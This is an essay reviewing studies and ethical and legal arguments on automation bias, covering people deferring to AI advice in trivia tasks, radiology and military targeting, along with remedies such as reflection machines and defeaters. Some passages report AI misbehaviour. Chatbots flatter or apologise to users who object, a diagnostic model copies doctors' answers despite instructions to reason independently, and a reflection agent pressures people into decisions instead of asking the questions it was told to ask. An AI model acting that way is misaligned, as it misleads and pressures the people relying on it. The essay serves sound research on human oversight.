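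### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people the option not to answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in written sources, so that the language model they used would almost always get them wrong.

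In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the second study, average confidence also rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unasked, and the share of declined questions fell from 35% to 1%.

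Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegating was sensible depends on what the participants knew, and they had no obvious reason to expect an AI system to fail at film trivia. When money was at stake, a correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and declining to answer cost nothing, so answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought the AI was right more than half the time. Some better models did get most of the easier questions right when the researchers tried them.

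Participants without AI also answered too often. Fewer than half of their answers were right even with money at stake, so they would have earned more by declining some of the questions they tried. People who already guess too readily will accept any plausible answer, so the effect is less specific to AI. Money made people more careful with AI. They asked for its advice less often and got more answers right, but they still declined only 2% to 8% of the questions.

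Most of these cases are neither weak nor strong automation bias, because someone who has no idea what colour the uniform was has no evidence against the AI's answer. The fall in correct answers is more relevant, since it means some people who would have answered correctly gave the AI's wrong answer. Some may have asked the AI before trying to remember, which would be the weak form, and others may have remembered the film correctly but doubted themselves, which would be the strong form. The researchers compared one group with another, so the results don't show what anyone remembered before seeing the advice.

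### People who had already answered

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments most relevant to strong automation bias. Students first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. The researchers told them not to use outside sources and excluded anyone who admitted doing so. The students then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. Students could question the model for up to five minutes and then answer again.

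On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Some students learned the correct answer after each discussion and others did not. The researchers then looked at the fifth question, where the model always disagreed with the student.

The third experiment had 420 students. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer. Some students had no discussion and saw only a one-line hint from "The LLM Assistant".

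| | Model right on the first four questions | Model wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Discussion, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, since each group has only about 40 to 60 students. But students without feedback clearly did not learn that the model was unreliable. Nearly half of those whose model had been wrong every time gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 3% would have switched by chance.

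These students had formed a view, knew that the model contradicted it and abandoned it, as strong automation bias requires. It is less clear whether they were biased. Students got about half of the 30 questions right, no better than chance, and the researchers chose some questions on which each student was confidently wrong. Students who received feedback could see how often they were wrong. If the model had been right four times out of four, including twice when it disagreed with them, following it on the fifth question made sense even though the model turned out to be wrong. Students without feedback could not compare the model's record with their own, but many people would reasonably expect a language model to know more physics than they do.

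Across all conditions, 42% of students switched after a discussion and 17% after a hint, which raises another doubt. The instructions for the discussions mentioned only "an advisor", without saying that it was a machine. A student who is convinced by an argument for a wrong answer believes it because of the reasons offered, as he might after reading a misleading textbook, so he isn't deferring to anyone. The hints contained no reasons, so the students who switched after one must have relied on the source or had second thoughts of their own. Without a human hint for comparison, their behaviour doesn't show a special regard for machines.

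The fourth experiment did compare machines with people, by having other participants play the adviser in some conversations. Nobody learned whether their adviser was a person or a language model. In the first discussion in which they disagreed, the model persuaded 83% of people and human advisers persuaded 50%. But the model's messages were about four times as long, and it had an answer ready for questions on which human advisers often argued for something they didn't believe. These differences could help explain its advantage, which the abstract describes as greater trust in the model.

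People's guesses about their adviser help separate these explanations. Almost everyone who talked to the model recognised it as an AI, so those conversations offer little comparison. Of those who talked to a person, 53% thought they were talking to an AI. Their persuasion rate was 51%, compared with 47% for the others, and the difference was not significant. With about 120 final discussions, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it found no sign that people defer to an adviser simply because they think it is a machine.

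People did react more to the model's record than to a person's. When the adviser was right on half of the earlier questions, the model's success rate fell from 74% in the first discussion to 55% in the last, while human advisers went from 50% to 45%. This resembles algorithm aversion, since errors reduced the model's success rate more, although that rate also started higher. It fits the idea that many people start with a high opinion of AI and revise it only when they find out that it was wrong. In an earlier experiment, even students who had seen the model get four questions wrong in a row followed it 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about. That record gave them little reason to follow it, although on that last question the researchers had made it equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

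These findings do not rule out overtrust in AI systems whose mistakes people rarely discover, such as chatbots that give medical or legal advice. Nor do they rule out people following a machine without thinking it superior. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) observe that earlier research attributes overreliance either to confidence in AI's judgement (the overtrust account) or to a wish to save attention (the cognitive-heuristic account). They propose that people also feel pressure to conform because algorithms have legitimacy in society and at work. A student who knows the answer may switch to the algorithm's answer because disagreeing with it feels wrong.

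### Displayed reasoning and arguing back

Many chatbots now display a "chain of thought", intermediate text that the model generates before its answer, or a summary of it. Lack and colleagues argue that this text makes people more likely to see the system as a mind that reasons as they do. In their view, this resemblance makes deference possible, but people don't defer to everyone who can think, and they defer to the system if they also believe that it knows more than they do. Lack and colleagues worry that when a system succeeds at narrow tasks, people will wrongly conclude that it is broadly superior.

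Lack and colleagues argue this without reporting an experiment of their own. They cite studies in which the displayed steps did not match how the model had reached its answer, and another in which a meaningless explanation was enough to increase trust. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, discussions had a larger effect than hints, which is consistent with this view, but students could argue with the model and no one saw its chain of thought. Displayed reasoning could also help people, because it is easier to find a false step in an argument than to judge a bare answer. A suitable experiment would have people record their own answer and rate the system's ability against theirs, then give them the same wrong answer with and without the reasoning.

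A person without a second source may try to check a chatbot by objecting to its answer. This helps only if the chatbot drops wrong answers more often than right ones. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and keeps 65% of its answers after an objection, whether they are right or wrong, an answer it keeps is still 80% likely to be right. If it keeps 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, that likelihood rises to about 89%.

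When Alnasser and colleagues objected to language models' answers, the models maintained their claim in 65% of responses and softened it in another 18%. They also validated the user, for example by apologising or praising the objection, in 85% of responses, and more than half of the explicit apologies came with an unchanged claim. These rates combine right and wrong claims, so they don't show how informative an objection is. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because a different language model classified the responses and agreed with a human expert only 71% of the time on whether and how the claim had changed.

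In the experiment, the models referred the user to an outside authority, such as a doctor, in 57% of their replies to objections about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice. They did so in only 6% of replies when the question had a single factual answer, although such answers are usually the easiest to look up. The experiment involved no human users, so it does not show whether an apology reassures people or a firm reply persuades them.

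## Whether the two forms are wrong in different ways and need different remedies

A radiologist may follow a wrong label without examining the scan, or he may examine it, see signs of cancer and follow the label anyway. Either way, the patient's cancer goes untreated. Jovchevski and colleagues think he acts wrongly in both cases, but in different ways. In the first, the weak form of automation bias, he neglects the patient, and in the second, the strong form, he gives up a judgement that was his to make. If they are right, a remedy that makes people check the evidence may not stop them from deferring to the machine.

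They separate moral wrongs, such as neglecting a patient, which breach what people owe to one another, from ethical wrongs, which concern how to live one's own life. Three of their four arguments against the strong form are ethical, because they concern what deference does to the operator's own autonomy. The fourth concerns the people his decision affects.

### Neglecting to look

An operator who follows a machine without checking can be negligent even though he means no harm. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that he ought to have known better, because the evidence was available to him and his job required him to use it, and that he exposed other people to an avoidable risk.

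This holds only if the check was worth making. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent in civil cases if he skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A rational person makes the same comparison when deciding whether to check a machine's output. A clerk who skips a three-minute check when errors are rare and easy to correct may therefore show weak automation bias without being negligent. Jovchevski and colleagues limit their claim to high-stakes decisions, where such exceptions should be less common.

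People who look without taking in what they see are harder to judge. The students in Manzey's experiments who opened every reading did what most rules about checking would require. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, explains that in English criminal law a person is negligent if he takes an unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would not take, whether or not he is aware of the risk. Carelessness in examining the readings could fit that description, but a court could not detect it from a log of which ones a person opened.

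Coco writes mainly about operators who supervise weapons. In his example, a drone misidentifies a civilian car as an enemy military vehicle, and its operator approves the strike. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime, and an operator who trusted the identification did not know that he was attacking civilians. Coco argues that this mistake would usually clear him, however unreasonable it was, as long as it was honest. A country could convict him if its own war crimes law covered negligence, and Coco suggests that lawmakers consider this change, perhaps with shorter sentences.

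### Acting against one's own belief

In the lung-nodule example, the radiologist discharges the patient although the warning signs have convinced him that the nodule is probably not benign. Jovchevski and colleagues first assess him by procedural accounts of autonomy, which hold that an action is a person's own if it comes from beliefs and desires that he formed and endorsed in the right way. These accounts also require that he not act on manifestly inconsistent beliefs, which the philosopher John Christman defines as beliefs that a person could easily bring to mind and recognise as incompatible. The radiologist believes that the patient needs a follow-up but acts as if she doesn't, so on this view he is not governing himself.

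But his belief may concern only part of his evidence. Suppose that the warning signs alone lead him to put the chance of cancer at 60%, and that the system labels 10% of malignant nodules and 90% of benign ones as benign. If its errors are independent of his, the odds of cancer after a benign label are:

(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.17

This is a probability of about 14%. He can consistently think that the nodule looks malignant and that, given the label, it probably isn't.

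Discharging the patient could still be a serious mistake. If missing a cancer is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up, she should have the follow-up whenever the chance of cancer is above one in 21, or about 5%. In that case, the radiologist's error was to treat the label as enough to decide what to do. The warning signs he noticed did not outweigh the label as evidence about the nodule, but they left enough doubt to justify another scan. The patient can complain about this without relying on any theory of the radiologist's autonomy.

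Perhaps he has already taken the system's record into account and still believes that the nodule is malignant. Discharging the patient would then go against his belief, but it is hard to see in what sense he thinks the system knows better. He might believe both that the nodule is malignant and that the system knows better, without ever having put the two together. These beliefs would be plainly inconsistent, but he could fix that by giving up either one, so the demand for consistency gives him no particular reason to overrule the machine.

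Jovchevski and colleagues admit that this argument covers only some cases. If an operator is unsure of his own assessment and has autonomously come to trust the system more than himself, they see no inconsistency in his deferring, because that follows from his own deliberation.

### Trust that errors do not change

For the unsure operator, Jovchevski and colleagues turn to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who held that autonomy includes the ability to examine one's motives and change them. They extend this to beliefs. An operator trusts a system because he has seen it give correct answers, so evidence that it is giving wrong ones should weaken his trust. If errors recur and his trust stays the same, they suspect it is not really his own.

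A reviewer objected that someone can think a system wrong in one case and still reasonably consider it more reliable than himself. Jovchevski and colleagues agree that one error need not change anyone's mind, but they think that past some threshold, unchanged trust suggests that a person is not exercising his capacity to revise his beliefs.

That threshold is hard to find, because another error may justify only a small drop in trust. Someone who has seen five errors in 100 outputs and then sees another should raise his estimate of the error rate from 5% to only about 6%. An operator may also not count contrary evidence as an error by the machine. If he decides every time that the gauge must be wrong, he will never record a mistake by the machine and will see no reason to trust it less.

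He could still notice how often he and the machine disagree. Suppose that he is right 70% of the time and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 34% of cases if the machine is right 90% of the time, and in 46% if it is right only 60% of the time. If he knew his own accuracy, he could begin to suspect the machine after a few hundred cases without ever learning a correct answer. An operator who always sides with the machine and never counts the disagreements cannot correct his trust this way. That is close to the failure Jovchevski and colleagues describe, though he may simply not have thought to keep count.

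The trust game cited for the strong form can't show that trust persists through errors, because each player received advice only once. Experiments by Jones and colleagues come closer to testing this. A model's bad record made students much less likely to follow it if they had learned the right answers, but made no clear difference if they hadn't. Trust that persists through errors may therefore reflect missing feedback more than a loss of autonomy.

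Unchanging trust is also not unique to strong automation bias. An operator who never checks finds no errors, so his trust is even less likely to fall.

### Regarding oneself as a judge

On substantive accounts of autonomy, a person can lack autonomy because of what he believes about himself, however carefully he came to believe it. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an operator who defers to a system against the evidence may no longer see himself as a legitimate authority on the tasks he shares with it. They attribute this mainly to how organisations arrange the work, including pressure to follow the system and the loss of skill that comes from following it.

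Deferring on one question does not imply that a person no longer considers himself fit to judge. A family doctor who accepts a cardiologist's diagnosis still trusts himself to decide when to refer a patient and what to do next. A trainee who doubts his own reading of a scan may be right. The argument is most convincing for an experienced specialist who could judge the case but no longer thinks it is his place to do so.

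Researchers would have to ask such people how much they trust their own judgement. Participants in several of the experiments were more confident with AI than without it, but they were rating answers they had reached with its help. They could have been confident in those answers while having little confidence in their own judgement.

Even if the argument is correct, it gives poor grounds for blaming the operator. If years of audits have taught a radiologist that his disagreement is unwelcome, his hospital has wronged him, whatever he then does to his patients.

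### Reasons owed to the person affected

The remaining argument comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where some philosophers and lawyers object that a machine can't appreciate the worth of a human life, so leaving it to kill people disrespects them. On this view, a weapon needs a human operator so that someone accountable for the decision exercises moral judgement.

Jovchevski and colleagues infer that the operator has to justify his decision with facts about the case. In strong automation bias, he relies on a belief about the machine instead, and can say only that it has generally been reliable, although there was evidence against its output. They consider this insufficient when someone's life or other basic interests are at stake. They even think an error made this way is morally more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system to which people had openly delegated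 the decision.

A machine's reliability can be a good justification, though. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines a system called DocBot that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, compared with 80% for doctors, and asks how often doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If each diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and the errors are independent, a doctor and DocBot will disagree about 26 patients in 100, and DocBot will be right about 18 of them. A doctor who always overrules it will misdiagnose those 18 and diagnose the other eight correctly. If he knew DocBot's record, telling the 18 that he had judged their cases himself would not console them.

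The argument is stronger when the decision depends on more than facts. A good record may show that a system is usually right about whether nodules are malignant, but not whether a 14% chance of cancer is worth another scan to this patient, or whether an attack will kill too many civilians for what it achieves. Someone has to make those value judgements. Coco points out that the Rome Statute's crime of causing excessive civilian harm requires the attacker to have made that judgement himself. An operator who left it to a machine probably couldn't be guilty of the crime.

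Jovchevski and colleagues allow an operator to follow the system after reflecting critically on the case. A radiologist who weighed the warning signs, judged that the system's record outweighed them, and ordered a follow-up because some doubt remained could explain this reasoning to the patient. A radiologist who noticed the signs but gave them no thought fails in his duty. But an operator who never looked has even less to tell the patient, and Jovchevski and colleagues accept that this argument applies to some extent to the weak form.

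Their comparison with autonomous systems makes most sense as a complaint about pretence. A patient may accept a diagnosis because she thinks a doctor made it. In-Mind suggests that human involvement may only make people feel better about an AI system, and says there is limited evidence that oversight reduces its risks. If the doctor approves whatever the system recommends, the patient is worse informed than if the hospital had told her a machine decided. The hospital may bear more of the blame for that than the doctor.

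### Which operator deserves more blame

Criminal law usually treats taking a known risk as worse than overlooking one, which suggests the strong form is worse. Some definitions of war crimes include recklessness, which means accepting that a result may follow without being certain that it will. Coco thinks recklessness could cover an operator who foresaw that the machine might be wrong and had reason to be more careful, but not one who had no reason to doubt it.

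Coco also discusses wilful blindness, in which someone realises that a fact is very probable and avoids confirming it so that he can deny knowing. Another legal scholar, McFarland, has proposed counting this as knowledge under the Rome Statute. Coco notes that the International Criminal Court has not endorsed the idea in any case, and that the operator might still lack the intent to attack civilians.

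Coco does not distinguish operators who had seen contrary evidence from those who had not. The table applies his analysis to both.

| What the operator did | Form | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had no reason to doubt the machine and did not look | Weak | No | No | If a reasonable person would have looked |
| Suspected an error and avoided looking | Weak | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
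| Saw contrary evidence but thought the machine was right | Strong | No | If he foresaw that it might be wrong | If his trust was unreasonable |
| Realised that the machine was wrong and let it fire | Neither | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A person who avoids looking can therefore be as guilty as one who looks and defers, and morally he may be guiltier. A pilot who reads his gauges, considers the warning panel's record and concludes that a gauge must be faulty has at least taken care, unlike one who never looked at them. Deferring knowingly is worse when the operator thinks the machine is probably wrong but follows it to avoid trouble, or when he ignores a specific reason not to rely on it, as the loan officer did.

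The distinction between weak and strong bias shows what the operator had seen. To blame him fairly, people would also have to know how likely he thought an error was and whether he had good grounds for that estimate.

### Targets approved in seconds

Lavender, the Israeli army's system for listing potential targets in Gaza, is a test case for where automation bias ends. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine claiming that analysts approved some targets within seconds. They classify the killings as misuse of the system, not automation bias, to the extent that the analysts had no time to check.

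This covers the analyst who could not check. It does not cover one who could have taken longer but thought the system was good enough, or one who noticed a sign that a target was a civilian and approved him anyway. We cannot tell from the reported pace of approvals how many analysts were in each position, so some approvals may have involved bias while the operation as a whole was misuse.

Blaming the commanders who set the pace creates a legal difficulty. Coco explains that a commander answers for his subordinates' conduct only if it was criminal, and analysts who honestly believed the machine may have committed no crime. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (2026), he imagines a general who uses an autonomous weapon in a city although he knows it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. Under pressure to achieve results, the general dismisses concerns,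 and the weapon destroys a school.

This general goes ahead despite contrary evidence about the weapon's record, even if he has none about the school. He need not overtrust the weapon, since he may accept the risk. But judges of the International Criminal Court held in 2009 that a person must be almost certain of a consequence to count as knowing that it will occur, so accepting a risk may not be enough to convict him. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026), which analyses systems used in Gaza, proposes adapting the rules on command responsibility and on accessories to crimes.

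### What a remedy has to achieve

Verification prompts, training and accountability mostly aim to get people to check a system's output. Once the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, providers of those systems will also have to enable the people overseeing them to be aware of automation bias. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A warning about bias would not, for example, give an analyst more time to check a target.

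Reducing deference can also do harm. If the machine is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, he makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases by always following it. If a remedy makes him keep his own answer in a random half of their 340 disagreements, he avoids 35 of the machine's mistakes but adds 135 of his own, doubling his total to 200. Coco gives the real example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, reportedly in part because the crew did not trust a computer's assessment of the situation.

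A remedy for the strong form must help people recognise when the machine is wrong. Researchers who count only how often people follow bad advice could mistake general distrust of the machine for success.

### Deciding before the advice appears

Requiring people to record their own decision before they see the machine's advice targets the weak form, because they have to consider the evidence first. They may not look carefully, but they can no longer use the machine's answer in place of their own.

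Answering first does not reliably stop people from deferring. Every student in Jones and colleagues' third experiment had answered first, and 42% still gave up a correct answer after a discussion with the model. The players in the trust game had also judged their partners before they received the advice.

These experiments can't show whether deciding first makes people defer less than seeing the advice at once, because every participant decided first. The usual measure of over-reliance is also hard to use for this comparison. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct initial decision after wrong advice, which can't be observed in people who made no initial decision. A trial would have to compare the final answers of people who decided first with those of people who saw the advice at once. It would have to do this both when the advice was wrong and when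 it was right, because people tend to cling to answers they have already given, so deciding first could also lead them to reject good advice.

The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a trial in which some doctors received an AI model's opinion before giving their own and others received it afterwards. Although instructed to reason independently, the model often mirrored doctors who went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the doctor's three initial diagnoses all overlapped with the model's output 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the model did (consistent with 14 of 29 cases and 1 of 29). For recommended next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

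If a doctor decides first and the model copies his diagnosis, its agreement is no evidence that he is right, and he may become more confident in a mistake. A hospital could avoid this by having the model produce its answer before it receives the doctor's. Deciding first may also take doctors longer. In one analysis, those who saw the model's answer first were 92 seconds faster.

### Explanations

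Some explanations make a machine's output easier to check. If missing an error is as bad as losing 500 minutes, and marks on an image cut a radiologist's check from three minutes to 30 seconds, checking becomes worthwhile at an error rate of 0.1% instead of 0.6%. Easier checking counters the weak form. As expected, Vasconcelos and colleagues found more over-reliance when explanations were harder to understand.

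Other explanations only make the answer sound better. Vered and colleagues (2023), cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found that explanations did not systematically make people less likely to accept wrong suggestions and sometimes made them more likely to. Jones and colleagues' discussions, which gave students arguments for a wrong answer, also misled more of them than one-line hints did.

The effect may depend on who reads the explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* discusses an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of skin diagnosis whose title refers to "divergent impacts" of explainable AI on clinicians and lay people. A clinician can compare an explanation with what he sees on the skin, while a lay person may have little to judge it by except how plausible it sounds.

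An explanation helps someone who already has the contrary evidence only if it exposes a fault in the machine's reasoning. The radiologist might overrule a benign label if the system displayed the features it had used and smoking was not among them. A longer argument that the nodule is benign would probably make him more willing to discharge the patient.

### Questions from a reflection machine

Jovchevski and colleagues prefer remedies that add "epistemic friction", meaning features that make people think before they accept an output. One is the reflection machine, which Haselager and colleagues proposed for medicine in 2024. It questions the user instead of giving another answer. It might ask a doctor why the system made its recommendation, point out an atypical patient or inconsistent data, or ask about a less likely diagnosis. In the version Jovchevski and colleagues describe, the user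 must engage with it before acting.

Jovchevski and colleagues expect reflection machines to work against both forms. A radiologist who had not looked at the nodule's edges would have to go back to the scan to answer a question about them. One who had seen the edges would have to consider why he was disregarding them. But he could answer that the system is usually right, and a machine that accepted any reply would let him carry on. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory questions can become a formality, and recommend unpredictable follow-ups that respond to what the user has written. They also accept that reflection machines don't suit decisions that people must make in seconds.

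A reviewer asked whether people might come to over-rely on the reflection machine itself. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the risk is smaller because its output is questions, not factual claims. Their own examples make this doubtful, since pointing out an inconsistency is a claim that one exists. A doctor who receives no question about smoking may also wrongly assume that smoking doesn't matter, just as a pilot may assume that all is well when no alarm sounds.

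They also rely on techniques for keeping language models within bounds, but instructing a model to ask good questions does not guarantee that it will. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits an AI agent that guided people's reflection in a randomised trial. The agent was instructed to ask gently challenging questions but almost never did, though it did obey an instruction to obtain a decision at each step. People who answered the same decision questions in a journal came to no harm, and the audit attributes the difference to pressure from an agent that waits, follows up and asks again.

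The audit recommends limiting how often such an agent demands a decision and not letting it praise an option while asking the user to choose. The agent was not checking another machine's advice, so the trial is not evidence about automation bias. It does suggest that a poorly designed reflection machine could hurry people into decisions they have not thought through.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite no trial in which a reflection machine led people to follow fewer wrong recommendations. *It makes you think*, a 2025 paper on AI-assisted work, comes fairly close. It studied "provocations" added to an AI tool for making shortlists, and according to its title, they help restore critical thinking. In one questionnaire, people rated, for example, whether they had done things without thinking while using the tool. Their answers show how reflective they felt, but a person can feel reflective and still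 accept a bad shortlist.

### Counter-evidence on the screen

In epistemology, a defeater is information that takes away a person's justification for a belief. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) proposes building defeaters into automated systems. An undercutting defeater indicates that the system is unreliable in a particular case, and a rebutting defeater is independent information that its output is wrong. The proposal is meant for users who cannot verify the output themselves. Such users show neither form of automation bias, because they have no accessible evidence to neglect or discount.

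Jovchevski and colleagues apply the idea to people who do have such evidence, drawing on a 2025 framework by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman called "Design for Defeaters". Suppose a system recommends a diagnosis of Condition A based on a scan. A rebutting defeater could automatically display laboratory results from the patient's record that fit Condition B better. An undercutting defeater might warn that the scan is of poor quality. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias because they can highlight the evidence that contradicts the machine's recommendation.

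That makes them a good match for the weak form, since the doctor no longer has to search for the laboratory results. It is less clear why they would change the mind of someone who has read the results and still trusts the system more. An undercutting defeater seems better for him, because it gives him a reason to trust the system less in this case. If the scoring system had displayed a warning that its data included few gig workers, the loan officer might have paid more attention to a gap he already knew about.

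Jovchevski and colleagues cite no trial of defeaters. Skitka's scenarios are a rough substitute for a trial of rebutting defeaters. In them, students who read both sources side by side did not generally favour the computer, but they also knew how reliable each source was.

Researchers could adapt the design of *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). Participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person and rated their confidence. They then read a prediction and explanation from one AI, or from several in turn, and picked out the features each AI had highlighted, as an attention check. Finally, they predicted again. If researchers replaced the second AI with counter-evidence, the first prediction would show what people thought before the advice, and the attention check would help catch those who looked without taking anything in.

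Defeaters can also raise false alarms. Suppose one appears for 80% of a system's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. If the system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, users will see 170 defeaters, of which 80 (47%) are justified. If it is wrong in only ten, they will see 107, of which eight are justified, and they will soon learn to dismiss them. Jovchevski and colleagues recognise that too many defeaters could overload people or become routine, and leave the right number to be determined by research in each field. Defeaters will probably be hardest to use well with the most reliable systems, which people also have most reason to leave unchecked.
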